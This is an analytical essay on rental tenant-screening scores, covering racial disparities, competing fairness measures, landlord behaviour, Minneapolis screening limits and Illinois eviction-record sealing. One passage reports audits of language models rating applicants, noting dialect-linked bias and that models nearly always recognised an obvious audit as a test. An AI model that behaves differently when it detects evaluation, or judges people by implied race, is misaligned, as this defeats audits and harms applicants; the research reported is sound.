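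The effect of these stand-ins alone can be estimated from people with no late payments from 1997 to 2020. In that group, Black people's average score in 2012 was about 13 points lower than white people's. Payment history can't explain that difference, so it must come from things like account age and the amount of credit in use. But the overall gap is 98 points. Most of it comes from missed payments and would remain even if a developer removed every suspicious-looking input.

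Missing information can also harm renters. Liao and colleagues note that screening reports usually leave out on-time rent payments. Only about 13 percent of renters have these payments in their credit reports, according to VantageScore's *New Analysis Finds Millions of Renters Become Mortgage Eligible*. Research cited by the Kansas City Fed suggests that including them can raise low scores. Without them, a renter with an old medical debt and ten years of perfect rent payments may look worse than someone with no debts and no rental history.

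The outcome a model learns to predict can also differ by race, because eviction filings depend on landlords' decisions as well as tenants' behavior. Lodermeier compared minority and white tenants who had the same landlord and the same rent, and found that landlords filed when minority tenants owed 4.5 percent less, or about $133. That is four or five days' rent on a $900 apartment, so this difference can explain only a little of the national gap.

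But Lodermeier's comparison leaves out differences between landlords. The American Prospect (2025) describes a study by Alexander Ferrer at the University of California, Los Angeles, which found that the city's largest corporate landlords disproportionately evicted Black tenants, often from neighborhoods with few Black residents. If Black renters more often have landlords who sue quickly, a model trained on filings will overstate their risk.

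### Three ways to measure fairness

People who disagree about whether a score is fair often have different measures in mind. One is whether landlords refuse the same share of applicants from each group. Another is whether the score wrongly flags the same share of each group's applicants who would have paid (the false positive rate). A third is whether the score means the same thing for everyone, so that applicants scored at 20 percent risk have a 20 percent risk whatever their race.

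Credit scores fail the last two tests in opposite directions. Bakker and colleagues found that, among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 percent of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt within four years, compared with 47 percent of white people. By that measure, Black borrowers' scores are too high. Yet among people who didn't fall behind, Black people had started with scores averaging 71 points lower than white people's, a large disadvantage for reliable borrowers.

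Both findings are correct, and better modeling can't eliminate both disparities. If the company adjusted its score so that 650 meant the same risk for everyone, Black borrowers' scores would fall further, including those of people who would have repaid.

### Why the measures conflict

A little algebra shows where the conflict comes from. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of a group that would default. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of those defaulters whom the score flags. Let PPV be the precision (its other name is positive predictive value). The score correctly flags *b* × TPR of all applicants in the group. Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones, so multiplying the two gives the false positives as a share of all applicants. Dividing by 1 − *b*, the share who would have paid, gives the false positive rate:

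FPR = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Suppose 10 percent of renters in group A would default, compared with 5 percent in group B. In each group, a score flags 60 percent of the renters who would default, and half of all the renters it flags would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 100 | 50 |
| Refused | 120 | 60 |
| Refused but would have paid | 60 | 30 |
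| Share of all applicants refused | 12% | 6% |
| Share of reliable applicants refused | 6.7% | 3.2% |

A refusal is equally likely to be right in groups A and B, but a reliable applicant from group A is twice as likely to be refused as one from group B.

The landlord could use a more lenient cutoff for group A to bring its false positive rate down to 3.2 percent, but would then accept people from group A while refusing people from group B with the same risk. To equalize refusals at 90 per group, the landlord would have to turn away another 30 people from group B. Fewer than half of them would have defaulted, because the landlord would already have refused the riskier ones. Setting cutoffs by race also raises legal problems.

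Bakker and colleagues cite a general proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan from 2016. When the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in another, no score can both indicate the same risk in each group and have the same average in each group among people with the same outcome, unless it predicts perfectly.

Greater accuracy still helps. If precision rose to 80 percent, the false positive rates in the example would fall to 1.7 and 0.8 percent. Group A's reliable applicants would still be twice as likely to be refused needlessly, but the gap would shrink from about 3.5 percentage points to less than one.

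Lowering the cutoff for everyone can also shrink the gap, without any change to the model. In TransUnion's 2018 figures, a lower cutoff meant far fewer needless refusals but more defaults for the landlord.

When scores are used to refuse people a home, the false positive rate seems the most important of the three measures, since it measures how often applicants who would have paid are turned down. Landlords care more about precision, the share of their refusals that avoid a loss. A vendor that reports only precision, or only that its score means the same thing for everyone, leaves out most of what a reliable applicant would want to know.

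### Are the differences in risk real?

The usual defense of unequal results is that the groups really do differ in risk and the score only reports it. The credit data give this defense solid support. Black borrowers missed more payments than white borrowers with the same score, so VantageScore understated the difference in how often the two groups fell behind. If rent payments follow the same pattern, a lender's or landlord's losses are not an illusion created by a biased formula. (Whether they do follow it is uncertain, since people often pay rent before credit card bills.)

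The defense is weaker for eviction records, because the base rates are counts of filings, which depend partly on landlords' decisions. Nationally, Black adults were nearly five times as likely as white adults to live in a household facing a filing. According to a National Women's Law Center analysis that Pappoe cites, Black women were about twice as likely as white renters to be behind on rent during the pandemic. If missed rent differed by that much in ordinary years, something else would have to account for the remaining factor of about two and a half in filings.

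That comparison is rough because the figures come from different years and populations, and being behind on rent could mean owing $50 or $5,000. Larger debts may explain some of the unexplained difference. Landlord size is unlikely to explain all of it. Large landlords in Boston filed at two to three times the rate of small ones, so landlord size could produce a gap of two and a half times only if nearly all Black renters had large landlords and nearly all white renters had small ones.

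Court fees provide cleaner evidence that filing rates reflect more than tenants' reliability. *The Racially Disparate Influence of Filing Fees on Eviction Rates* estimates that a $76 increase in the fee landlords pay to file lowers the filing rate by 1.71 percentage points. The effect appears to be larger in majority-Black neighborhoods. A higher fee doesn't make tenants more reliable, but a model trained on filings would score tenants in courts with lower fees as riskier. Low fees also encourage serial filing, which Hepburn, Louis and Desmond (2020) found was more common against Black and Latinx renters.

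Judgments are less sensitive to fees. The same $76 lowers the judgment rate by only 0.49 percentage points. About one in ten Black adult renters faced a judgment each year, compared with 2.5 percent of white ones. If a score is equally precise for both groups and catches an equal share of cases in each, the formula with these rates gives reliable Black renters a false positive rate 4.3 times that of reliable white renters. With filing rates, the ratio would be 5.7. Predicting judgments instead of filings would therefore reduce the disparity, but most of it would remain.

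So the defense is partly right. Groups do differ in how often they miss payments, but filing rates probably exaggerate the differences in missed rent. Vendors with rent ledgers could check this by comparing how much rent Black and white tenants with the same score later missed.

### What audits have found

There appears to be no public audit by race of the main commercial scores. The nearest equivalent is Bakker and colleagues' work on VantageScore, which measured missed debt payments, not missed rent. A proper audit of a rental score would link past applicants to their census answers, as that study did, then report refusals, false positives and precision for each group at the cutoffs landlords use.

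In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 18 general-purpose language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to rate fictional applicants for a $1,500 apartment from 0 to 100. Every applicant earned $60,000, had a credit score of 680 and good references, and had no missed rent or evictions in the past five years. The descriptions differed only in race, sex, age, citizenship and education, and each model rated all 32 combinations ten times.

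Black applicants received 1.62 points more than white applicants on average, and all 18 models scored Black applicants higher. Women received 0.72 points more than men. White men without a degree had the lowest average, 86.6, which was 3.6 points below the average for Black women with a degree.

Chupilkin's experiment tests whether a model responds to race itself, and it finds a small effect in Black applicants' favor. It doesn't show that automated screening favors Black renters, because it gave every applicant the same income, credit score and clean record, and differences in those account for most of the disparity in rental scores. All the applicants also looked strong, so a difference of a point or two would rarely change a decision unless the landlord's cutoff fell in that range.

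Models can respond differently when race is only implied. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, gave ten models 260 statements in different varieties of English, with the meaning held constant. They measured how likely each model was to describe the speaker, as a prospective tenant, with words such as "reliable" or "lazy". For African American English, positive words were about 20 percent less likely than for standard American English, while negative words were only slightly more likely. For Nigerian Pidgin, negative words were about 20 percent more likely. The models described speakers of standard Nigerian English slightly more favorably than speakers of standard American English.

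These effects were only modestly larger than the effects of swapping trivial details, such as whether someone liked red or blue. The researchers measured word probabilities, not decisions to accept or refuse. Still, the results are a reason for caution about software that summarizes applicants' emails for a landlord, because the writing may suggest an applicant's race even when nobody states it.

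Results can also depend on how researchers build the test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the person's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable demographic difference. The models nearly always identified an obvious audit as a test, and being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic trait. Chupilkin's prompts state the applicant's race outright, so the models in that study may have been responding partly to the test.

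The direction of bias has also changed over time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of résumé screening, OpenAI's 2023 model favored white candidates by 2.12 percentage points, its 2024 model favored Black candidates by 0.61 points, and its 2026 model showed no gap. A tenant-screening company that tested its software with one of these models would need to test it again after switching to another.

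## Do landlords decide better with a score than without one?

A score that disadvantages some groups more than others may still be an improvement if the landlord would otherwise decide on worse grounds. No public study appears to have tested this by giving scores to half of a group of similar landlords and comparing how much rent each half lost or how many good tenants it refused. Eric Dunn told Shelterforce that no studies show any real benefit from the information screening companies sell. TransUnion's figures suggest that its score ranks renters by risk, but they don't show that it does so better than an experienced landlord.

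### How landlords choose on their own

The sociologists Eva Rosen, Philip Garboden and Jennifer Cossyleon interviewed 157 landlords who rent out cheaper homes in Baltimore, Cleveland, Dallas and Washington. According to the American Sociological Association's *Study Explores the Role of Landlords in Housing Discrimination* (2021), larger and more professional landlords mostly used software to check income, credit, criminal records and past addresses. Small landlords went by gut feeling about an applicant's appearance, manner and family. Some visited applicants' current homes, and some checked whether the children were clean.

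In Local Housing Solutions' *How Do Landlords' Screening Processes Discriminate Against Tenants?* (2024), Garboden explains that the small landlords considered credit scores useless in low-income neighborhoods because the scores didn't distinguish good tenants from bad ones there. The Midwestern ledgers give this view some support, since screening reports there didn't reliably predict which accepted tenants would pay. But that doesn't show that home visits predict rent payments any better, and they leave more room for prejudice. Garboden says these landlords often checked how well an applicant matched a stereotype, and that they scrutinized women and people of color much more closely.

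Experiments confirm that prejudice affects who gets a home. Christensen, Sarmiento-Barbieri and Timmins (2021), in *Racial Discrimination and Housing Outcomes in the United States Rental Market*, tested how property managers respond to inquiries from renters of different races. They found discrimination against Black and Hispanic renters in most cities, and the pattern of replies predicted who moved in. Inquiries come before anyone orders a screening report, so a score can't help an applicant whose first email gets no answer.

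### So's experiment with simulated reports

Wonyoung So's *Which Information Matters?* (2022) is the most direct test of how landlords use a score. Its 209 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, said they were currently renting out a home in the United States. Each judged 25 invented applicants, for a total of 5,225 decisions. They could accept, refuse, or accept with a security deposit of up to three months' rent.

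All the applicants had fair credit, and the reports left out their names. Five had no court record, ten had an eviction record and ten had a criminal record. Half of the eviction records and half of the criminal records were relatively minor, such as an eviction case that a judge had dismissed. The rest were serious, such as an eviction order. The reports came in three formats. One showed only that a record existed. Another gave the details, including how the case ended where the record showed it. The third showed a risk rating of low, medium or high, with the details one click away.

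The published results imply these acceptance rates, counting acceptances with a deposit:

| Applicant's record | Existence of record only | Details | Risk rating, details one click away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| Eviction filing with no outcome, dismissed or settled | 74% | 74% | 65% |
| Eviction order | 73% | 68% | 42% |

Landlords who could read that a case had ended in a dismissal or settlement were no more lenient than those who knew only that some eviction record existed. Even with the details in front of them, they accepted applicants with a filing only slightly more often than those with an order, and that difference could be chance. The paper concludes that landlords treat a filing as if it were an executed eviction. (Strictly, the serious records were court orders, so the experiment shows landlords treating a filing like a judgment.)

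The rating had a much larger effect. For an applicant with an eviction order, a high-risk rating cut acceptance from 68 to 42 percent, although landlords could read the same details in both formats. Among applicants accepted with a deposit, the average deposit required rose from about 1.25 months' rent for a low rating to 1.6 for medium and 1.75 for high. The paper calls this automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's judgment even when other relevant information is available.

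The experiment also found what the paper calls blanket rules, under which any record counts against the applicant whatever the circumstances. About half of the landlords whose written explanations were analyzed described such a rule for evictions, whereas 60 percent said they considered the details of criminal records. Landlords still accepted about three quarters of applicants with an eviction filing when the report showed no rating, often with a deposit.

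It's less clear that following the rating was a mistake. In the experiment, So used a sensible rule that always rated filings medium and eviction orders high, so no landlord saw a wrong rating. To show that landlords trust a score too much, an experiment would need to include some bad scores and test whether landlords noticed. The rating helped in one respect, which was that landlords distinguished more between filings and orders. The gap in acceptance widened from about 7 percentage points to 23, but only because landlords became harsher on both, and much harsher on orders.

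The participants had no money at stake and had to spend at least a minute on each report, while a busy leasing office might spend less. About 87 percent of them managed ten or fewer homes. Because the reports carried no names, the experiment can't show whether a score makes landlords less prejudiced.

### How often landlords follow the recommendation

TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), which So also worked on, surveyed 407 landlords and 1,106 renters in California. TechEquity campaigns on technology and housing. Nearly two thirds of the landlords received a score or a recommendation from their screening company. Ten percent received only a score and 28 percent only a recommendation, without the full credit or court records behind it. Thirty-seven percent said they followed the result, and 60 percent said they reviewed it individually.

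TechEquity describes all these scores and recommendations as "AI-enabled", but some may be simple checklists. Landlords may also have been unsure what they were buying. About half said they used Zillow, but TechEquity notes that Zillow supplies the underlying records and doesn't make its own recommendation. Some of those landlords may use a second service, or may have counted an ordinary credit score as a risk score.

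The survey gives only weak support to TechEquity's claim that automated screening falls mostly on the most vulnerable renters. Landlords with one to four homes made up 57 percent of the sample and 62 percent of those who followed the recommendation. That means about 40 percent of them followed it, compared with 33 percent of larger landlords. In a survey of this size, that difference could be due to chance. Among landlords charging the lowest rents, 40 percent followed the recommendation, barely above the average. TechEquity also reports that Black and Latino renters were much less likely than white renters to have an application accepted, even after adjusting for income, but it acknowledges that the survey can't show that automated screening caused this.

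Only 35 of the 1,106 renters, or 3 percent, could name the company that had screened them, while 76 percent named their landlord or property manager instead. Someone who doesn't know a screening company exists is unlikely to ask it to correct a mistake.

Without a score, landlords often apply their own rules, which can be just as rigid. When an applicant didn't meet their standard on eviction history, 58 percent of landlords said they would refuse automatically, and only 22 percent said they would look at the rest of the application.

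### The case for one rule for everyone

CDIA argues that one rule for everyone leaves less room for prejudice, and quotes the passage from Rosen, Garboden and Cossyleon's study about small landlords judging "messy homes" and "unruly children". It doesn't mention that the researchers criticized both landlords' personal judgment and screening software, which they thought favors people who have rarely faced hardship or discrimination.

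Garboden does concede that some algorithmic approaches do better than gut feeling at treating applicants alike when they have the same finances but differ in race. That seems right, and it's an advantage of scoring. A landlord may reject an applicant on a first impression before looking at a pay stub, but an accent can't affect a formula that uses only financial records.

A fixed rule is also easier to test. An auditor can run the same file through the software under two different names and see whether the answer changes, which nobody can do with a landlord's memory of a home visit. But CDIA says screening companies often don't know what the landlord finally decided, so the evidence may be split between the two. A vendor's records might show identical recommendations for Black and white applicants even if the landlord overruled them more often for one group.

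Even a fixed rule contains human judgments, made earlier by different people. Barbara Kiviat, Sara Sternberg Greene and Hesu Yoon interviewed 88 people involved in leasing decisions in Durham, North Carolina, and San Jose, California. According to Duke Law's *Professor Sara Sternberg Greene discusses the impact of negative records* (2025), some large landlords told their screening company to ignore medical debt even after the company showed them that this debt helped predict missed rent. These landlords saw illness as bad luck and credit card debt as irresponsible, although people often pay for a medical emergency with a credit card.

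Tenants with eviction records got no such exception. A review of the study in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, explains that landlords who used algorithms had to overlook a problem for every applicant or for none. They wouldn't excuse blameless tenants with an eviction because they feared letting in the worst ones too. Small landlords could ask what had happened, and they were also more willing to forgive a serious criminal record if the explanation persuaded them. Such discretion can help a tenant with a ten-year-old conviction, but it also lets a landlord inspect children for cleanliness.

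Whether a score reduces prejudice depends on which of their older screening practices landlords drop when they start using it. A small landlord who orders a report but still visits the applicant's home can reject the applicant out of the same prejudice as before, and can now also reject them because of the score.

### Minneapolis limits what landlords can check

If a report reassures landlords about applicants they would otherwise stereotype, taking information away could increase discrimination. A Minneapolis law made it possible to test this. From June 2020, it barred landlords with 15 or more homes from using credit score cutoffs, evictions more than three years old or most older convictions. It also limited the use of strict income minimums. Neighboring St. Paul introduced nearly the same rules nine months later.

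For *The impact of renter protection policies on rental housing discrimination*, Gorzig and Rho (2025) emailed landlords in both cities from January 2020 to February 2021 under names that suggested a white, African American or Somali American applicant. Their main analysis uses 1,429 emails to companies, 944 sent before the Minneapolis law and 485 after it. They counted how often the landlord replied positively, for instance by offering to show the home. The table gives the change in the rate of positive replies after the law, relative to white names, in percentage points.

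| | Somali American names | African American names |
|---|---|---|
| All homes in Minneapolis | −16 | −17 |
| Two or more bedrooms | −24 | −24 |
| Studios and one-bedroom homes | −7 (may be chance) | −8 (may be chance) |
| Men's names | −23 | −25 |
| Women's names | −10 (may be chance) | −7 (may be chance) |
| Minneapolis compared with St. Paul | −35 | −31 |

The comparison with St. Paul is meant to remove the effects of anything that changed both cities, such as the pandemic. It roughly doubles the estimate, but much of the increase comes from an odd change in St. Paul. The reply rate for white names there fell by 19 points, while the rate for Somali American names stayed the same. Gorzig and Rho suggest landlords may have been trying to counteract racism after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis, a week before the law took effect. If Minneapolis landlords would have done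 the same without the law, the larger figures are right. The estimates of 16 and 17 points don't depend on that assumption, so they seem safer, although the margin of error around each extends from about zero to more than 30 points.

Three findings make it more believable that the law was responsible. Discrimination grew most for larger homes, the same homes whose advertisements landlords changed. The share of ads for these homes that stated a credit score requirement fell from 8.9 to 2.3 percent, and the share that ruled out people with criminal records fell from 10.6 to 4.5 percent. The effect was also concentrated in neighborhoods with more reported crime. Leaving out south Minneapolis, where the protests after Floyd's murder did the most damage, barely changed the results.

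The effect may have been unusually large because Minnesota had suspended most evictions at the time, which made a bad tenant harder to remove. *Discrimination During Eviction Moratoria* (Arefeva, Jowers and colleagues, 2024) used more than 25,000 rental inquiries across the country and found that property managers discriminated more against minority renters while eviction bans were in force. That supports the idea that landlords stereotype more when a mistake would hurt them more. It also suggests that the Minneapolis law might do less harm in ordinary times.

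The study provides little evidence about scores in particular, because the law restricted several kinds of information at once and landlords could still read an applicant's credit report. The concentration in high-crime neighborhoods suggests that the limits on criminal records mattered more than the ban on credit score cutoffs. Gorzig and Rho also measured replies to a first email, not who got the home, so their experiment couldn't detect any benefit the law may have had later in the process for a renter with a four-year-old eviction.

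### Why hiding a record can help or harm

The effect of hiding information depends on how choosy the landlord is. Suppose 30 of 100 applicants in group A have a court record, compared with 10 of 100 in group B. If applicants with a record default 35 percent of the time and the others 5 percent, the average risk is 14 percent in group A and 8 percent in group B. The cutoffs below are the earlier ones, 16 percent for a landlord who can find an average tenant within two weeks and 9 percent for one who can find one at once.

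| | Accepted from group A | Accepted from group B |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord sees records, either cutoff | 70 | 90 |
| Records hidden, cutoff of 16% | 100 | 100 |
| Records hidden, cutoff of 9% | 0 | 100 |

With the more lenient cutoff, hiding the records helps everyone who has one. With the stricter cutoff, a landlord who illegally judges applicants by their group refuses all of group A, including 70 people with clean records. Hiding records could therefore help group A in a city with many empty homes but hurt it in a crowded one. Real landlords know more about each applicant, and many wouldn't discriminate this way, so the actual effects should be less extreme.

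### What the hiring studies add

Gorzig and Rho review economists' debate over the same problem in hiring. "Ban the box" laws, named for the box applicants tick to admit a conviction, stop employers from asking about criminal records on the first application form. Agan and Starr sent employers fictitious applications from young men before and after such laws took effect. At employers that had asked about criminal records, white applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the question was removed and 43 percent more afterward. Doleac and Hansen also found that the laws increased discrimination against young Black men.

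Later work is more mixed. Burton and Wasser showed in 2024 that Doleac and Hansen's result depends on how the statistical model is set up. Craigie, and separately Shoag and Veuger, found that the laws helped people with records get public-sector jobs, with little sign of more discrimination. Rose found negligible effects on the job prospects of people with records. These studies don't overturn Agan and Starr's experiment, which measured callbacks directly, but a wider gap in callbacks doesn't always seem to lead to fewer jobs.

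The closest parallel to rental scores is probably Bartik and Nelson's study of laws that restrict employers' credit checks, which appear to have made it harder for Black applicants to match with a job. Landlords should be less likely than employers to fall back on stereotypes, because an employer usually wants the best candidate, while a landlord may only need someone who will pay the rent and look after the home. This difference should be smaller when landlords have several applicants to rank.

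The Minneapolis and hiring studies are fair evidence that hiding information from landlords won't by itself make them more open-minded. They are weaker evidence for scores, because an accurate report showing that an applicant has no convictions and has paid rent on time could reassure a suspicious landlord just as well.

### When the answer is only accept or decline

A landlord who receives only a recommendation can't tell whether "decline" reflects five unpaid landlords or one dismissed court case, and won't notice an obvious mistake, such as a conviction in a state where the applicant has never lived. CDIA says landlords can always see the full report, and that their contracts often require someone to check that the records belong to the applicant. But the front-line staff who meet the applicant and could most easily notice a mismatch often have no access to the report.

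Dillon Forst, a renter in San Diego County, describes a similar problem in CalMatters' *People — not computers — should be deciding* (2026), an opinion piece. Forst and his wife had received an approval email and signed lease documents, but the apartment company's income check kept delaying them. An employee acknowledged a calculation error, but the problem remained unresolved. Forst had spent eight years as a mortgage banker and could check the arithmetic, but he couldn't inspect the software. Most applicants would have had even less idea what to challenge. This is one side of a dispute, and it concerns an income calculation rather than a risk score.

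Screening companies and landlords each hold the other responsible for a refusal, and both are partly right. CDIA notes that landlords know things about the applicant that the screening company doesn't. Garboden found that managers of large buildings had little authority to overrule the computer, partly because an exception for one applicant could lead to a discrimination complaint from another. One manager told Greene and her colleagues about turning away a parent of two whose debts came from leaving an abusive relationship. The manager said fair housing law required screening everyone the same way, though the law may not be that strict. In earlier interviews that So cites, independent landlords wanted full control over whom they rented to, but also wanted the screening company to decide for them.

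It would be reasonable to hold the screening company and the landlord each responsible for what they can control. Only the company can check that its records are matched correctly and that its score predicts what the company claims, while the choice of threshold, the hearing of explanations and the making of exceptions are up to the landlord alone. Each should also be able to explain its part to the applicant. CDIA itself says that renters would benefit from refusal notices that give reasons, as lenders' notices already do.

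Landlords could also allow exceptions without going back to gut feeling. A company might let one named person overrule the software for reasons written down in advance, such as a mistaken match, a dismissed case or a voucher that covers most of the rent. If the company kept a record of every request, including the ones it turned down, an auditor could check whether applicants of one race were getting most of the exceptions.

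## Does screening on eviction records reduce displacement or add to it?

Screening turns some applicants away even when landlords make exceptions carefully. Landlords and vendors usually count evictions only among the tenants they accepted. To find out whether screening reduces displacement, researchers would also have to track the applicants who were refused. Those applicants may rent from another landlord, who may or may not evict them later, or they may find no home of their own.

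### One landlord's evictions and the whole city's

Suppose a city has 1,000 rented homes, all occupied. One large landlord owns half of them and small landlords own the rest. In a given year, 800 of the households each have a 5 percent chance of eviction and the other 200 each have a 30 percent chance. When both kinds of household are spread evenly between the large landlord and the small ones, the large landlord evicts 50 households a year and the small landlords evict another 50. The large landlord then starts refusing all higher-risk households and fills its homes with lower-risk ones.

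| | Evictions by the large landlord | Evictions by small landlords | Households with no home of their own | Total displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody screens | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Small landlords house everyone refused | 25 | 75 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 refused households find no landlord | 25 | 70 | 20 | 115 |
| Refused households all find cheaper homes | 25 | 65 | 0 | 90 |

In the second row, the large landlord has halved its eviction rate without preventing any evictions in the city. RealPage reported 38 percent fewer skips and evictions at one large landlord, a figure that covers only the first column.

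In the third row, 20 of the refused households move in with relatives, and 20 safe households from outside the city take the homes. Evictions across the city fall by five, because nobody can evict a household that has no lease, but total displacement rises by 15. This total counts a household that doubles up the same as an evicted one, which is crude, but leaving out doubled-up households would be worse. Screening can displace even people who have never faced eviction. Benfer (2026), writing for the Eviction Lab, describes a son who had to double up with relatives because of a false match with his father's eviction record.

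The last row shows the outcome supporters of screening hope for. The refused households end up in homes they can better afford, and their chance of eviction falls from 30 to 20 percent.

In practice, some refused households might find better-suited homes while others find none. Let *q* be a refused household's chance of eviction if the landlord had accepted it, *r* its chance in the next home, and *s* the share of refused households that find no home. Ignoring the households that take their places, screening reduces displacement only if

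*s* < (*q* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

With *q* at 30 percent and *r* at 20 percent, the limit is 12.5 percent, so if more than one in eight refused households can't find a home, the harm outweighs the benefit of better matching. If the next home is no easier to afford, *r* equals *q* and the limit is zero.

No public study appears to measure these quantities for a commercial score, or to estimate a score's effect on displacement in any other way. A screening company could answer part of the question by linking its past applicants to address histories and court records. Applicants just above and just below a landlord's cutoff should be nearly alike, so differences in where they lived a year later would show the effect of a refusal. This comparison wouldn't show the total effect on displacement in a city, because somebody else moves into each home that a refused applicant loses. To estimate the total,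 researchers would need to compare areas where many landlords adopted a score at different times.

### A natural experiment in Illinois

The closest evidence concerns eviction records, not scores. In May 2021, Illinois ordered its courts to seal eviction cases filed during the pandemic, from March 9, 2020, through March 31, 2022. Cases filed from April 1, 2022, were public again, while the earlier ones stayed sealed. A landlord screening tenants could therefore see a case filed in early April but not a similar one filed in late March.

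Liao and colleagues used this change to estimate the effect of the public record separately from that of the lawsuit or the loss of the home. The law let researchers request sealed files, so they could follow both groups of tenants in Cook County, which includes Chicago.

They first checked whether sealed cases appeared in the database of Record Information Services, a company that compiles Illinois court records. When the law passed, courts had to seal about 14 months of existing cases, and more than 96 percent of those stayed in the database. Of the cases sealed at filing during the policy's last four months, 0.4 percent appeared there. After sealing ended, the share rose to 68 percent.

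The difference makes sense because data companies copy new filings so quickly. A score that used this database would therefore have kept counting sealed cases. The check covers only one company, and others may delete sealed cases more reliably.

### What happened to tenants with public records

The main comparison covers tenants sued between December 1, 2021, and July 31, 2022, four months on either side of the change. Liao and colleagues looked for 16,735 of them in address histories from Infutor, a data firm that gathers addresses from sources such as phone bills, voter files and magazine subscriptions. They found 4,144, or 25 percent. Of these, 1,813 had filings from the sealed period and 2,331 from the public period.

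For each group, they measured how tenants' housing changed from the year before the filing to two years after it. They attributed any extra change in the second group to the public record. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the public record, both groups' housing would have changed in the same way. The groups had similar housing trends in the year before the filing, which makes the assumption more plausible. The last three columns show the estimated effect of public filing in percentage points.

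| | Sealed group after 12 months | Effect after 12 months | Effect after 24 months | Effect after 12 months, adjusted for season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved at least once | 29.0% | +5.5 | +3.5 | +2.2 (may be chance) |
| Moved to a different zip code | 23.8% | +5.7 | +3.2 | +3.1 (may be chance) |
| Living doubled up | 18.8% | +3.1 | +2.6 (may be chance) | +1.3 (may be chance) |

A public record leads to more moves even though it should make the next home harder to get. Liao and colleagues suggest that tenants with a visible record give up sooner on finding their own lease and move in with someone they know. *Regulating evictions*, a policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR on the Midwestern rent ledgers, reports that tenants moved out four to five months after the filing on average. Most would therefore have looked for their next home within the first year, which fits this explanation. But the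 Illinois study has no data on rental applications, so nobody knows how often landlords refused these tenants or whether the tenants gave up searching.

The estimates were similar for tenants who received an eviction judgment and tenants who didn't, which supports the view that a filing alone can affect where someone lives next.

A year after the filing, tenants with public records also lived in neighborhoods where the poverty rate was about 0.6 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. The average in the sealed group was 14.7 percent. The moves to less poor areas were mostly into homes where someone else already lived, such as a relative's, so the difference doesn't mean that the record helped tenants get better apartments. The difference had largely disappeared after two years, and it could be due to chance once the researchers adjusted for the season.

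### Homelessness and finances

Liao and colleagues found no effect of public eviction records on tenants' use of homelessness services in Chicago. By 9 to 11 months after the filing, about 1.5 percent of tenants with sealed records had entered a shelter, and a public record raised that share by an estimated 0.1 percentage points. The researchers call this a precise null result, which is fair if the question is whether large numbers of people enter shelters because of their records. But the margin of error extends to about 0.7 points, so the data are also compatible with a rise from 1.5 to 2 percent.

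The result also depends on what counts as homelessness. People who double up with relatives or friends don't appear in shelter data, and the federal housing department leaves them out of its homelessness count. The Department of Education includes schoolchildren who are doubled up. Liao and colleagues describe doubling up as a private safety net, but say it is unstable and often precedes a shelter stay.

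The financial results are much less informative. The researchers found no clear effect on credit scores, car loans, debts in collection or access to credit cards and similar accounts. But they couldn't rule out that, two years after the filing, a visible record had cut access to such accounts by 35 percent or raised debts in collection by $2,589, a 70 percent increase.

### How much of the effect is the season?

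The biggest weakness in the housing results is that tenants with sealed records were sued in winter and early spring, while those with public records were sued in spring and summer. More leases end in summer, and a tenant sued in April may have a tax refund to put toward a deposit. Liao and colleagues found that tenants sued after April 1 also moved and doubled up more from 2016 to 2018, when no such policy was changing.

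Subtracting that pattern removes more than half of the estimated effect on moving and on doubling up. The remaining effects a year after the filing are too small to distinguish from chance. For doubling up, the margin of error runs from a decrease of about 2 points to an increase of about 4, which includes both zero and the original estimate of 3.1.

Liao and colleagues still emphasize the larger estimates, with some justification. The results hold up when they use only filings within 45 days of April 1, which narrows the seasonal gap. The adjustment also relies on a seasonal pattern from a different population. Tenants sued in 2016 to 2018 moved less often and lived in areas with an average poverty rate of about 22 percent, compared with 15 percent for tenants sued after sealing ended. But the adjustment addresses an obvious problem, so the smaller figures deserve at least as much weight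 as the ones in the paper's summary.

The researchers also compared filings from just before and just after April 1, when the season is nearly the same, but the results were inconclusive. Large landlords tend to file in bulk in the first week of the month, often against tenants in poorer areas, so the two sets of cases differed in other ways. This second method also suggested more moves, but its estimate for doubling up after a year was 1.9 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

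### What the study can't tell us about scores

Infutor's data included nearly the same share of tenants from each period, which limits the bias from the low match rate. But the 75 percent of tenants who weren't matched may have been worse off, since people who move between friends' sofas leave few phone bills or magazine subscriptions behind. The study counts someone as doubled up only if they moved in with a person who had already lived there for at least six months and who stayed for at least six more. This definition misses short stays, but may include people who chose to move in with a new partner.

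The estimates are also too small because only 68 percent of the public filings appeared in the screening database. If the record affected only tenants whose filings appeared there, the effect on each of them would be about 1.5 times as large, or 4.6 points for doubling up without the seasonal adjustment and 1.9 points with it.

Sealing also hides only one filing. The tenants in the study had an average credit score of about 555 when their landlords filed, so a new landlord with a minimum credit score would probably have refused many of them anyway. Some had older filings that remained visible, and others acquired new ones. A risk score that uses credit and debts as well as court records might change little when one filing disappears. Someone with steady credit and a single filing might gain much more from sealing than the average tenant in Cook County did.

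The small effects could mean that landlords rarely refuse people over a recent filing, or that they refuse the same people on other grounds once the filing is hidden. The lower approval rates for Midwestern applicants with a past judgment suggest that the first reading is wrong, so the second seems more likely. It implies that the effect of a whole screening report, or of a score that combines everything in it, could be considerably larger than the effect of the eviction record alone. The Illinois data don't test this directly.

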